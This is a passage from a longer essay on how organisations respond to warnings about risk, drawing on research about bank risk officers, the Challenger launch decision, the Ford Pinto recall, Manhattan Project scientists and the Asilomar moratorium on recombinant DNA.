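A bank could try to correct this by hiring someone to think about risk full time. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Many banks responded by appointing a chief risk officer, an executive who monitors how much the bank could lose.

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the use of derivatives at 157 large American banks between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex and untested derivatives. Pernell told the University of Toronto that people had expected risk officers to make insolvency less likely, or at least to keep bank executives out of jail.

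One proposed reason is that chief risk officers were trying to maximise risk-adjusted returns, which means earning as much as possible for a given amount of risk, rather than to minimise risk. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), which summarises a talk by Dobbin, attributes this to their training. By contrast, professionals who help companies obey the law often exaggerate the legal danger, since this makes their own jobs more important.

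Suppose a bank's rules allow it to risk losing $100 million in a bad year, and it currently risks $60 million. A risk officer who wants to prevent losses will be glad of the $40 million margin, but one who wants to maximise risk-adjusted returns may see it as a wasted opportunity and look for a profitable way to use it. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell describes risk officers who thought such a margin for error didn't serve shareholders and promoted derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the allowable limits.

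Risk officers' calculations also depended on accurate estimates of risk. If a bond earns 6% and has a risk score of 3, it earns 2 points of return for each point of risk. A new derivative that earns 7% with a score of 2 looks better, at 3.5 points. But if its true score is 5, it earns only 1.4 points and is worse than the bond. Nobody has seen a new derivative go through a crisis, so even a risk officer who is very good at the mathematics can easily underestimate its risk and recommend the more dangerous investment.

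The other proposed reason is organisational licensing. It extends what psychologists call moral licensing, the tendency to feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. A trader who used to worry about a large position might stop worrying once the bank has an executive in charge of risk. If the executive assumes that the trader is still being careful, the bank's positions get less scrutiny than before.

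In American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence*, a banker named Blakely warned against letting managers hand responsibility for risk back to the risk officer. Blakely's bank charged each line of business for the capital needed to cover its possible losses and tied managers' bonuses to the result, to give them their own reason to care about risk. In a shareholder letter quoted by Governance Intelligence, Warren Buffett went further, arguing that a chief executive must not delegate risk control at all.

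Both of these explanations predict the growth in derivatives, so that growth can't show which one is right. But they suggest different remedies. If the problem is what risk officers aim for, a bank can instruct them to prevent losses and reward them for doing so. If the problem is licensing, a more cautious risk officer might make it worse, because traders would feel safer relying on someone they knew to be careful.

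Risk officers also worked for people who wanted higher profits. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016), an earlier version of the study, argues that risk experts secured their position by offering to increase value for shareholders, and that other powerful groups, particularly chief executives and fund managers, also played a part. Fund managers invest other people's money and hold large stakes in banks. From the 1990s, big investors pressed banks to pay executives for performance and to adopt risk management programmes that would raise risk-adjusted returns. A fund that owns shares in a hundred companies can survive the failure of one, so a bank's gamble threatens the fund less than it threatens the bank's own staff. Corporate governance guidelines also encouraged risk managers both to enforce the rules and to act as business partners, according to Mikes in *Risk Management at Crunch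 Time*.

Performance pay can make a bad gamble attractive to a chief executive. An executive might, for example, hold options to buy the bank's shares at today's price of $50. A cautious plan would keep the price at $50, so the options would earn nothing. A risky plan would have an equal chance of sending the price to $80 or $10. Shareholders would lose $5 a share on average, but the executive would gain $30 on each option if the plan worked and lose nothing if it failed, for an average gain of $15. Explaining the danger more clearly wouldn't change these payoffs. A risk officer who reports to the executive would also need some courage to oppose the plan.

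### When the law requires a risk officer

The banks in Pernell, Jung and Dobbin's study mostly chose whether to appoint a risk officer, which creates a selection problem. A bank might have hired a risk officer because it already planned to buy a lot of complicated derivatives. The appointment would then come before the growth in derivatives without causing it.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a natural experiment that partly avoids this problem. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a committee of directors devoted to risk. Banks with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used the law to study 94 banks between 2005 and 2015. It measured risk mainly by how much a bank's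 share price moved from day to day, and also by its average loss on the worst 5% of days in the year.

They first compared banks that had to add risk committees or risk officers with banks that already met the requirements when the law passed. If these committees and officers make banks safer, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to add them. They also compared banks just above each size threshold with similar banks just below it, where the law didn't apply.

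Neither comparison showed that a risk committee had any effect. The comparison around the size threshold did not show any effect of a risk officer either, while the other gave weak evidence that appointing one increased risk. Risk fell substantially across the banks after the law passed, whether or not a bank had just added a committee or an officer. Other parts of the law or the end of the financial crisis could have caused this.

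Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest why the requirement might have achieved so little. Banks may have treated it as a nuisance and appointed people without real power, or they may have appointed people who weren't qualified to spot serious problems. Some banks may also have discovered that they were taking too much risk and cut back, while others may have felt reassured by the new oversight and taken more. Banks did talk about risk more often. The word appeared in their annual reports 170 times on average in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

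These results don't directly contradict those of Pernell, Jung and Dobbin. The Cleveland researchers studied share prices rather than derivatives, mostly after the crisis, and their method provides little evidence about the very largest banks, which were far above the thresholds. A bank that appoints a risk officer because the law requires it may also behave differently from one that wanted a risk officer to help it grow. But if the appointment alone made traders careless, risk should have increased at these banks too, and the evidence that it did is weak. Organisational licensing is plausible, but nobody has clearly demonstrated it in banks. The case against relying on the job title alone is stronger, because neither study found that appointing a risk officer made a bank safer.

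The power of the risk staff seems to matter more. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American banks on the strength of their risk management rather than on whether it existed. Balasubramanyan and colleagues explain that the score combined six measures of a bank's risk officer and risk committee, including directors' financial experience and how often they met. Banks with strong and independent risk management took less risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also describe a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which found that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 when the risk officer reported to the board of directors.

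Banks that are already careful may be more willing to give their risk staff power, which would make that power a sign of caution rather than its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this by using changes at similar banks to predict changes at each bank, but that is less convincing than a natural experiment. Their finding is still a useful supplement to the Cleveland study. It is much easier to write a law that requires a bank to hire a risk officer than one that makes the chief executive listen to that officer.

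In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) studied the independent directors of American banks, who don't otherwise work for the bank. Banks where more of these directors had financial expertise took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis and performed worse during it. The directors didn't necessarily cause the risk, because banks that planned to expand into complicated products may have recruited directors who understood them.

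If the expert directors did contribute to it, they may still have understood the risks. A bank's shareholders keep the profits when a gamble succeeds, but deposit insurers and taxpayers cover part of the loss when it fails badly enough. Directors represent the shareholders, and an expert is more likely than an amateur to notice that shareholders can gain from risks that are bad for everyone else. Knowing more about finance would then lead a conscientious director to approve more risk, unless the shareholders also had to pay when it went wrong.

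## Engineering warnings before the Challenger launch and the Ford Pinto recall

Like risk officers without real power, engineers who find a defect often know more about it than the people who decide what to do. The best-documented example is the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended a delay because of the cold. The motor racing case that the business students worked on was a disguised version of the launch decision.

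### The night before the launch

Each booster came in sections, and rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between them. Every joint had a primary ring and a backup. When the rocket ignited, the joint flexed, and the primary ring had to move into the gap before hot gas escaped. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, trusted the backup only for about the first sixth of a second. Cold rubber is hard and moves slowly, and Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with it to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

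Boisjoly and others later described that evening to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident. The forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had got past a primary ring and blackened the grease around nearly a third of the joint. But gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C), leaving less soot. Boisjoly couldn't say how likely a failure was, and had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rings spring back.

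At about 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's staff in Utah began a conference call with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch unless the rings were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, thought the engineers' data didn't justify a delay. He recalled objecting that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule at the last minute, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the rule might prevent a launch until April.

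Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint on a pad. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw that they weren't getting through. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Joe Kilminster and another manager then made the decision among themselves, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary one didn't. NASA asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

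Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had been reversed without his noticing. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. That evening its engineers tried to show that the rockets would fail, and Lund testified, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that no such proof was possible, since five of the joints held even on the fatal flight.

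When the evidence is inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case loses. The usual rule required proof that a launch was safe, so the soot found in boosters from earlier flights and the cold forecast would have stopped Challenger. This time the engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe, and their argument showed only that the cold might be dangerous. A manager could therefore understand it fully and still approve the launch.

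The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's comments had made much difference to him. Boisjoly thought the managers were under a lot of pressure, but accepted their right to hear the engineers and then decide.

The officials who made the final decision to launch never learned of the dispute. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director was sure they wouldn't have launched below 53°F if they had. The commission agreed that a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. This is only weak evidence that understanding produces caution, because the officials were speaking after seven deaths and had every reason to believe that they would have stopped the launch. The managers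 who did listen to the engineers' objections, for about two hours, still went ahead with the launch.

NASA had called off a launch that same day because of crosswinds, but its launch rules had no minimum temperature for the joints. On the morning of the launch, an ice crew measured about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right-hand booster and didn't report it, because no rule mentioned surface temperatures. A temperature limit written down months earlier might have stopped the launch after two hours of argument had failed to.

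### How damaged seals came to seem safe

By then the shuttle had been flying with damaged seals for years. The simplest explanation is that managers knew of the danger and ignored their engineers to keep to the schedule. Estimates of the risk seem to fit this. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose one. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimates were much closer.

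However, engineers disagreed with each other too. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines, which were separate from the boosters, would cause a mission to fail:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
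| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers estimated the risk of failure at less than a thirtieth of what NASA's own engineers estimated. Feynman wasn't sure whether NASA's managers believed their own figure or used it to reassure the government that paid for the programme.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch as a case of misconduct but came to reject that explanation. She proposed instead the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to accept as normal something they would once have treated as a warning. According to her *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the booster team first treated each new kind of damage as a sign of danger. They then analysed it, found a cause specific to that flight, fixed what they could, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. When the next shuttle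 came back safely, that judgement became the standard for assessing later damage.

Before Challenger's last launch, officials noted that hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius on an earlier flight. Tests had shown that a ring could still seal until a cut was a full radius deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman thought this was a misuse of the term. If a new bridge carries its expected load and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all. The O-rings weren't supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why the damage varied so much between flights.

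In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan describes finding neither years of objections from engineers nor rule-breaking by managers in the archives. The records should show both if managers had simply overridden their engineers. The engineers who opposed the last launch had written the earlier analyses that accepted the damage. Mulloy had waived a launch restriction before six flights in a row, which shocked the commission, but a waiver at NASA was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for other parts of the shuttle too. Vaughan also found that 15 working engineers had taken part in the conference call, and that the commission called only the seven who opposed the launch to testify.

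Boisjoly's testimony partly supports Vaughan. He had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions, by which he meant those of earlier flights. But he insisted that no engineer in the Utah room had spoken in favour of launching. He and Vaughan could both be right, since the call connected three sites and an engineer who favoured launching might not have spoken up.

Other evidence fits her account less well. She argues that when Boisjoly warned of catastrophe in a 1985 memo, he was using an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts, so colleagues didn't read it as a strong warning. But the memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, describes his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, and that phrase isn't official terminology. Also, even if Mulloy's waivers followed the rules, his superiors didn't know about them.

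Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that the decision could not have been routine, because engineers had argued fiercely against it the night before. Allinson thinks that a manager who hears such a warning should pass it on even if no rule requires it, and that calling the result a mistake excuses the people responsible. After reading Vaughan's draft, Boisjoly complained, "You make us sound like puppets." Her own research also showed that senior officials had cut safety staff and testing.

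Vaughan's account seems stronger for the years before the launch than for the last night. The Presidential Commission had already described NASA and Thiokol as failing to recognise the problem, then failing to fix it, and finally treating it as an acceptable risk. But on the last night, four managers overruled engineers who pleaded with them. Normalisation helps explain why they found this easy to justify, since they had accepted damaged rings so often that the cold looked like one more variation.

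NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had also damaged earlier shuttles that returned safely. Vaughan quotes the programme manager, who at first doubted that foam was the cause, as saying "We were comfortable with it." The accident investigators adopted much of her theory, but this isn't independent confirmation because she worked with them and wrote a chapter of their report.

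### Why a close call can make people bolder

Case histories can't easily show whether surviving a danger changes how people judge it, so Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this with experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one, participants including students, NASA staff and contractors read about a manager who, short of time, skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated before launching an unmanned spacecraft. Only the ending varied. In one version the mission went smoothly, in another it failed because of the flaw, and in the third the flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and above the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

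In another experiment, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Everyone had the same estimate of the danger, but those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley argue that a near miss makes the odds feel less threatening without changing people's estimate of them. These people could still state the risk correctly, so on this account they became less cautious even though they understood the risk as well as before.

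It isn't always foolish to take comfort from past success, if the odds are uncertain. But the comfort should often be small. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the chance of losing a shuttle is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. If the chance is 1 in 100, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99^24, or about 79%. If it is 1 in 100,000, the probability is almost 100%. After 24 safe flights, the official's confidence in the more dangerous figure should therefore fall only from 50% to

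0.79 ÷ (0.79 + 1.00) = 44%

Even this assumes that nothing went wrong on those flights. Each damaged ring was evidence that the shuttle was less safe than its designers had intended, so an official who considered the damage might well have become more worried.

The experiments used imaginary missions, and nobody's life or career depended on the answers. But they suggest that people can become bolder after a near miss even without pressure from a boss or a customer. A small accident may therefore fail to teach people to take a large danger seriously, because if it does little harm, some will conclude that the safeguards worked.

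### A recall coordinator at Ford

Thiokol's managers heard a clear warning, whereas Dennis Gioia, who worked at Ford in the 1970s, had to decide whether scattered reports of burning cars amounted to one. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, first published in 1992, Gioia (2013) recalls joining the company in 1972 as an opponent of the Vietnam War who had criticised business ethics throughout business school. His friends were astonished that he took the job, but he told them he could do more to change companies from the inside.

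A year later Gioia was in charge of Ford's recalls. Reports began to arrive of Pintos, a small and cheap model, catching fire after being struck from behind at low speed. One report came with photographs of a car in which several people had died, but he filed it without marking it as special. Then he saw a burned-out Pinto at a Ford depot and was so horrified that he asked his department to consider a recall. His colleagues asked how many cases he had. In an interview for Corporate Crime Reporter's *Penn State's Denny Gioia and The Homicide Prosecution Of Ford Motor Company*, he remembered having to admit that he "didn't have anything". Everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

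The department later learned of crash tests Ford had run before the Pinto went on sale. The fuel tank had ruptured dangerously in eight of the eleven cars tested, and engineers had modified the other three to protect it. One possible modification would have cost $11 a car. The department compared the Pinto with competing small cars and found it was the worst, but not by much. Gioia again voted against a recall. Ford recalled the cars in 1978, three years after he left.

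He considers several unflattering explanations, such as that his principles were never sincere or that he was afraid for his job, but he prefers the explanation that he was following a script. In psychology, a script is a mental template for interpreting a familiar kind of situation and responding to it. He was overseeing about 100 recalls and had learned to look for frequent failures or an obvious cause. The Pinto reports showed neither, so they looked like the ordinary accidents he dismissed every day. Early on he had lain awake worrying that he had missed something, but he soon learned to suppress such feelings because he couldn't do the job otherwise.

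This script did not include asking whether an ethical question was involved. Gioia had firm views about how companies should behave, but had never worked out what those views required of someone working through a stack of accident reports. This resembles the difference between teaching people a general principle and teaching them about specific acts. Gioia doubts that codes of ethics help, for much the same reason. He suggests training in which a familiar routine goes wrong halfway through, so that people learn when to stop and think.

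Gioia wrote this account of himself nearly two decades later, and he acknowledges that readers might find it self-serving. It explains the first vote better than the second, when the department had the crash test results and deliberately compared the Pinto with its rivals. His colleagues apparently judged the car by what other companies sold, much as Schwitzgebel thinks people judge their own morals by their peers'. But Gioia took the same risk himself, like the mortgage bankers who bought houses before the crash. He owned a Pinto throughout this period and then sold it to his sister, which suggests that he wasn't knowingly trading lives for money.

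He believed for years that he had voted correctly, but later decided he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road.

Gioia's memories of the recall office are more reliable than the popular version of the story, which he partly repeats. In that version, Ford calculated that fixing the Pinto would cost $137 million and save only $49.5 million, counting each death at $200,000, and so chose not to fix it. But Ford prepared that analysis in 1973, when the Pinto had been on sale for about three years, to support its objection to a proposed safety regulation, and the analysis covered 12.5 million cars and trucks. It is not good evidence that Ford's executives weighed deaths in Pintos against $11 a car, although Ford did sell the car knowing that its fuel tank was weak. The law professor Gary Schwartz argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the Pinto's overall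 safety record was ordinary for a small car, though it did worse in fires after rear-end collisions.

### Warnings that people heeded

Engineers do sometimes persuade people to stop. Vaughan mentions that the booster engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had earlier got a launch delayed by two months. That delay was expensive because the programme relied on income from satellite companies and had to fly often to earn it. Delays were common. NASA postponed *Challenger* three times before its last flight and the previous shuttle seven times, and the press criticised NASA for being late.

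A better-known example is the Citicorp tower in New York. In 1978 its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, learned that the builders had bolted joints in the steel frame that he had expected them to weld. He calculated that the kind of storm that hits the city about once every 16 years could bring the tower down if a power cut disabled the machinery that steadied it. He told the owners, although this could have ended his career, and welders reinforced the joints at night over the following weeks. Most of the public heard about it only in 1995, when Joe Morgenstern described the repair in The New Yorker.

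Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later reassessed the tower with modern methods and found that the diagonal winds were less dangerous than LeMessurier had feared. The repair was still cautious, because the people involved gave up money and risked their reputations to reduce what they believed was a serious risk. But the owners hid the danger from the people who worked in the tower and lived nearby, so the case is a poor model of openness.

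LeMessurier had several advantages over Boisjoly. He had discovered the problem himself, he could speak directly to the owners, and he could offer them a repair that would end the danger without closing the building. Boisjoly could offer only a delay, perhaps followed by more delays. Having a workable remedy probably helped, as it did in the experiments on fear appeals. With one case on each side, though, we cannot tell which difference was decisive.

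Investigators choose what to study by its outcome, so collecting more disasters wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose engineers give 100 warnings, each about a danger with a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone if ignored, and managers act on 90 of them. Ignoring the other ten will lead to about one fatal accident. Investigators will study that accident, find the ignored warning, and perhaps conclude that managers don't listen, even though they acted on most of the warnings.

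After three books on how things go wrong, Vaughan studied air traffic control, a system that mostly works, in a book she lists as her "negative case" (Vaughan, 2024). Successes like these are harder to study than accidents because heeding a warning prevents the accident that would have provided much of the evidence for it. If NASA had waited for a warmer day and *Challenger* had returned safely, no commission would have collected the engineers' charts, and Mulloy could have gone on believing that the delay was unnecessary.

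## Scientists and leaders facing nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Its physicists thought their work might one day destroy whole nations, a far greater danger than the seven deaths feared by the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch. The physicists knew more about the danger than almost anyone else, and many recorded why they carried on.

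### Building a bomb before Hitler did

Most of their explanations begin with Germany, where chemists had split the uranium atom in 1938. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret memorandum, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory described fear of a German bomb as the main reason American scientists had pushed for one. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, one of the seven, later recalled a "most terrifying period" when he and others thought they were losing the race to Hitler. This was a replacement argument, in which a far worse government would build the bomb if the Allies held back.

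It is usually hard to tell whether people who make this argument mean it, because the rival keeps competing. In this case, an Allied intelligence mission had established by the end of 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The findings were secret, but according to Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, generally came to understand this anyway. Those who had joined only to deter Hitler had lost their reason to continue, and one of them left.

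Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, at a time when thousands of them were dying every day in the war against Germany. When Rotblat learned towards the end of the year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, he asked to go home. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the accusation was invented, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving.

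His colleagues therefore had no example to follow. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, said years later that he hadn't known of anyone who stopped work. If people judge themselves by their peers, as Schwitzgebel suggests, the order to keep quiet may have made others less likely to stop.

Rotblat probably had mixed motives for leaving. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the biographer Andrew Brown's view that the project partly pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and a diplomatic row over French scientists gave the head of the British team a reason to send non-British members away. Rotblat warned readers that he had left out personal matters, and his wife was trapped in Poland. The historian Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's post, noted that Rotblat stayed for eight months after Groves's remark.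 The news about Germany therefore explains his departure better than the shock at dinner.

Isidor Rabi never joined Los Alamos full time. According to Lamperti, he turned down the post of associate director mainly because he thought the Allies could lose the war without enough radar, which he was already working on. His wife also didn't want to move, and he had hated bombing since he saw photographs of an attack on Shanghai. Refusing was easier for Rabi than for most physicists because he already had war work he considered more useful.

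### Why the others stayed

Rotblat most often heard that his colleagues kept working out of curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and they put off the debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used.

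Some of those who stayed described themselves in much the same way, without the motive for unkindness that someone who left would have. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that they started for a good reason, then worked so hard and with such pleasure that "you stop thinking, you know; you just stop." After the first successful test, Feynman sat on a jeep playing drums, while Wilson sat moping and told him that they had made a terrible thing.

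In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (1982), Wilson describes calling a meeting in early 1945 to ask why the scientists were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. About twenty people came. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had advised Wilson not to hold the meeting, but came and dominated it. Oppenheimer argued that the governments about to meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations should know about the bomb when they planned the peace. The scientists worried that the army would keep it secret unless someone demonstrated it first, and they agreed to carry on. Wilson later called this conclusion a "rationalization".

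Wilson's memories aren't entirely consistent. Lamperti quotes an anniversary essay in which Wilson wrote that Germany's defeat had never made him think of reconsidering, and that he regretted not leaving. Perhaps he didn't reconsider when Germany surrendered in May because he felt that the meeting had settled the matter.

Edward Teller, who later helped invent the hydrogen bomb, made a similar argument in July 1945. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade the American government to start the atomic bomb project, wanted him to oppose the bomb's immediate use. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) answered that he worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and that no agreement could outlaw any one weapon. He thought the best hope was to convince everyone that the next war would be fatal, and that for this purpose "actual combat use might even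 be the best thing."

In one transcription of the letter, Teller adds that he would quit if Szilard's moral objections convinced him. In the copy published in *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012), he would "keep working" in that case. The first version makes more sense, since Teller had just written that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work. The second would fairly describe the colleagues who told Rotblat that the project should have stopped.

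Oppenheimer and Teller had come to regard the bomb's danger as a reason to finish it, because they thought the world needed to see how terrible it was. They may have been partly right. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki could be one reason. But the argument also let people keep doing work they enjoyed.

The same scientists could be very cautious about accidents. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, workers were preparing to purify uranium without knowing what it was for. The army had worked out that the plant would never hold enough for a bomb, but had not realised that far less uranium can start a deadly reaction in water. Feynman went there to explain. An officer wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics, but Feynman replied that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them. He explained the physics, and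 the engineers redesigned the plant. Understanding the danger changed what people did within months, but an explosion would have set the project back, so being careful also served the project's goal.

### The argument over how to use the bomb

*Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) points out that scientists in Chicago had solved most of their technical problems by 1945 and had more time to think. They held seminars on the future of nuclear energy despite army orders to meet only in twos and threes. Franck and colleagues predicted that other countries would need three or four years to catch up with the United States. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

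The memorandum proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Its argument was meant to persuade both optimists and pessimists about an international agreement. If an agreement was possible, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it needed. If an arms race was inevitable, America should delay its start and use the time to extend its lead.

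In July 1945, Szilard and 69 others signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms. Signing carried some risk. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, describes two later lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they left the project. He thinks officials used the lists to retaliate.

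Most of their colleagues also wanted some restraint, though it's hard to say how much. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported the votes of 150 people at the laboratory. Only 15% chose whatever use would end the war fastest with the fewest American military casualties. The largest group, 46%, preferred a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. Nobody defined that phrase, which could have meant bombing an empty bay or an occupied naval base. The other 39% wanted to begin with a harmless demonstration or keep the weapon secret.

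None of these proposals involved stopping work on the bomb, and Groves didn't intend to stop it either. Byers quotes Groves's record of a March 1945 conversation in which he and a senior official agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead". Groves also worried that failing to use the bomb would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the project.

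Four leading scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised the government on whether to demonstrate the bomb or use it militarily. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*, acknowledged that fellow scientists disagreed, but could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They knew the same physics as the Chicago group but disagreed with it about politics, in which they admitted having no special competence. Wellerstein adds that the project's scientists had put enormous effort into making the bomb deadlier and none into working out how a demonstration might succeed. The decision-makers therefore had a detailed plan for military use but only a suggestion for a demonstration.

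Szilard also took his case to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. As Szilard recalled it, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage in eastern Europe. Pessimists about AI warnings fear this reaction. Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw Szilard's petition before the attack on Hiroshima.

Scientific advice was more cautious in 1949. After the Soviet atomic test, the government asked a committee chaired by Oppenheimer whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The committee unanimously advised against it. According to Lamperti, Rabi and Enrico Fermi wanted the president to invite every nation to promise not to develop one, and argued that others could detect any test without inspectors. Fermi and Oppenheimer had both endorsed military use of the atomic bomb in 1945.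 By 1949 the war was over and America had a stock of atomic bombs to retaliate with, so restraint seemed to have much smaller downsides. Truman went ahead anyway, and the Soviet Union developed its own hydrogen bomb.

### Biologists call a halt

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, then teaching a laboratory course, heard that Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that caused cancer in hamsters and put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, recall that Pollack and a colleague drafted a warning letter to two journals but never sent it. Berg discussed the hazards with about eighty people in Sicily that summer, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts, and he put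 off the experiment.

The worry spread, and scientists at a 1973 conference decided to make it public. In July 1974 Berg and other prominent biologists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria a type of resistance gene their species did not already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, which are small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. The letter said scientists should "not undertake lightly" a third kind, joining other animal DNA to plasmids, but did not ask them to suspend it. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique, also signed.

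*Trust in Science* explains that researchers feared creating infectious DNA whose behaviour they couldn't fully predict. Nobody had been harmed, and the likelihood of harm was unknown. Before *Challenger*'s launch, uncertainty counted against the engineers who wanted to wait. The recombinant DNA researchers controlled the experiments they were uncertain about, so they could treat uncertainty as a reason to stop.

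The general halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants agreed that researchers should plan containment as part of every experiment and match it to the estimated risk. *CRISPR as agent* describes the four levels of physical containment as the meeting's most significant result. The strictest levels required special laboratories, and the participants still ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments.

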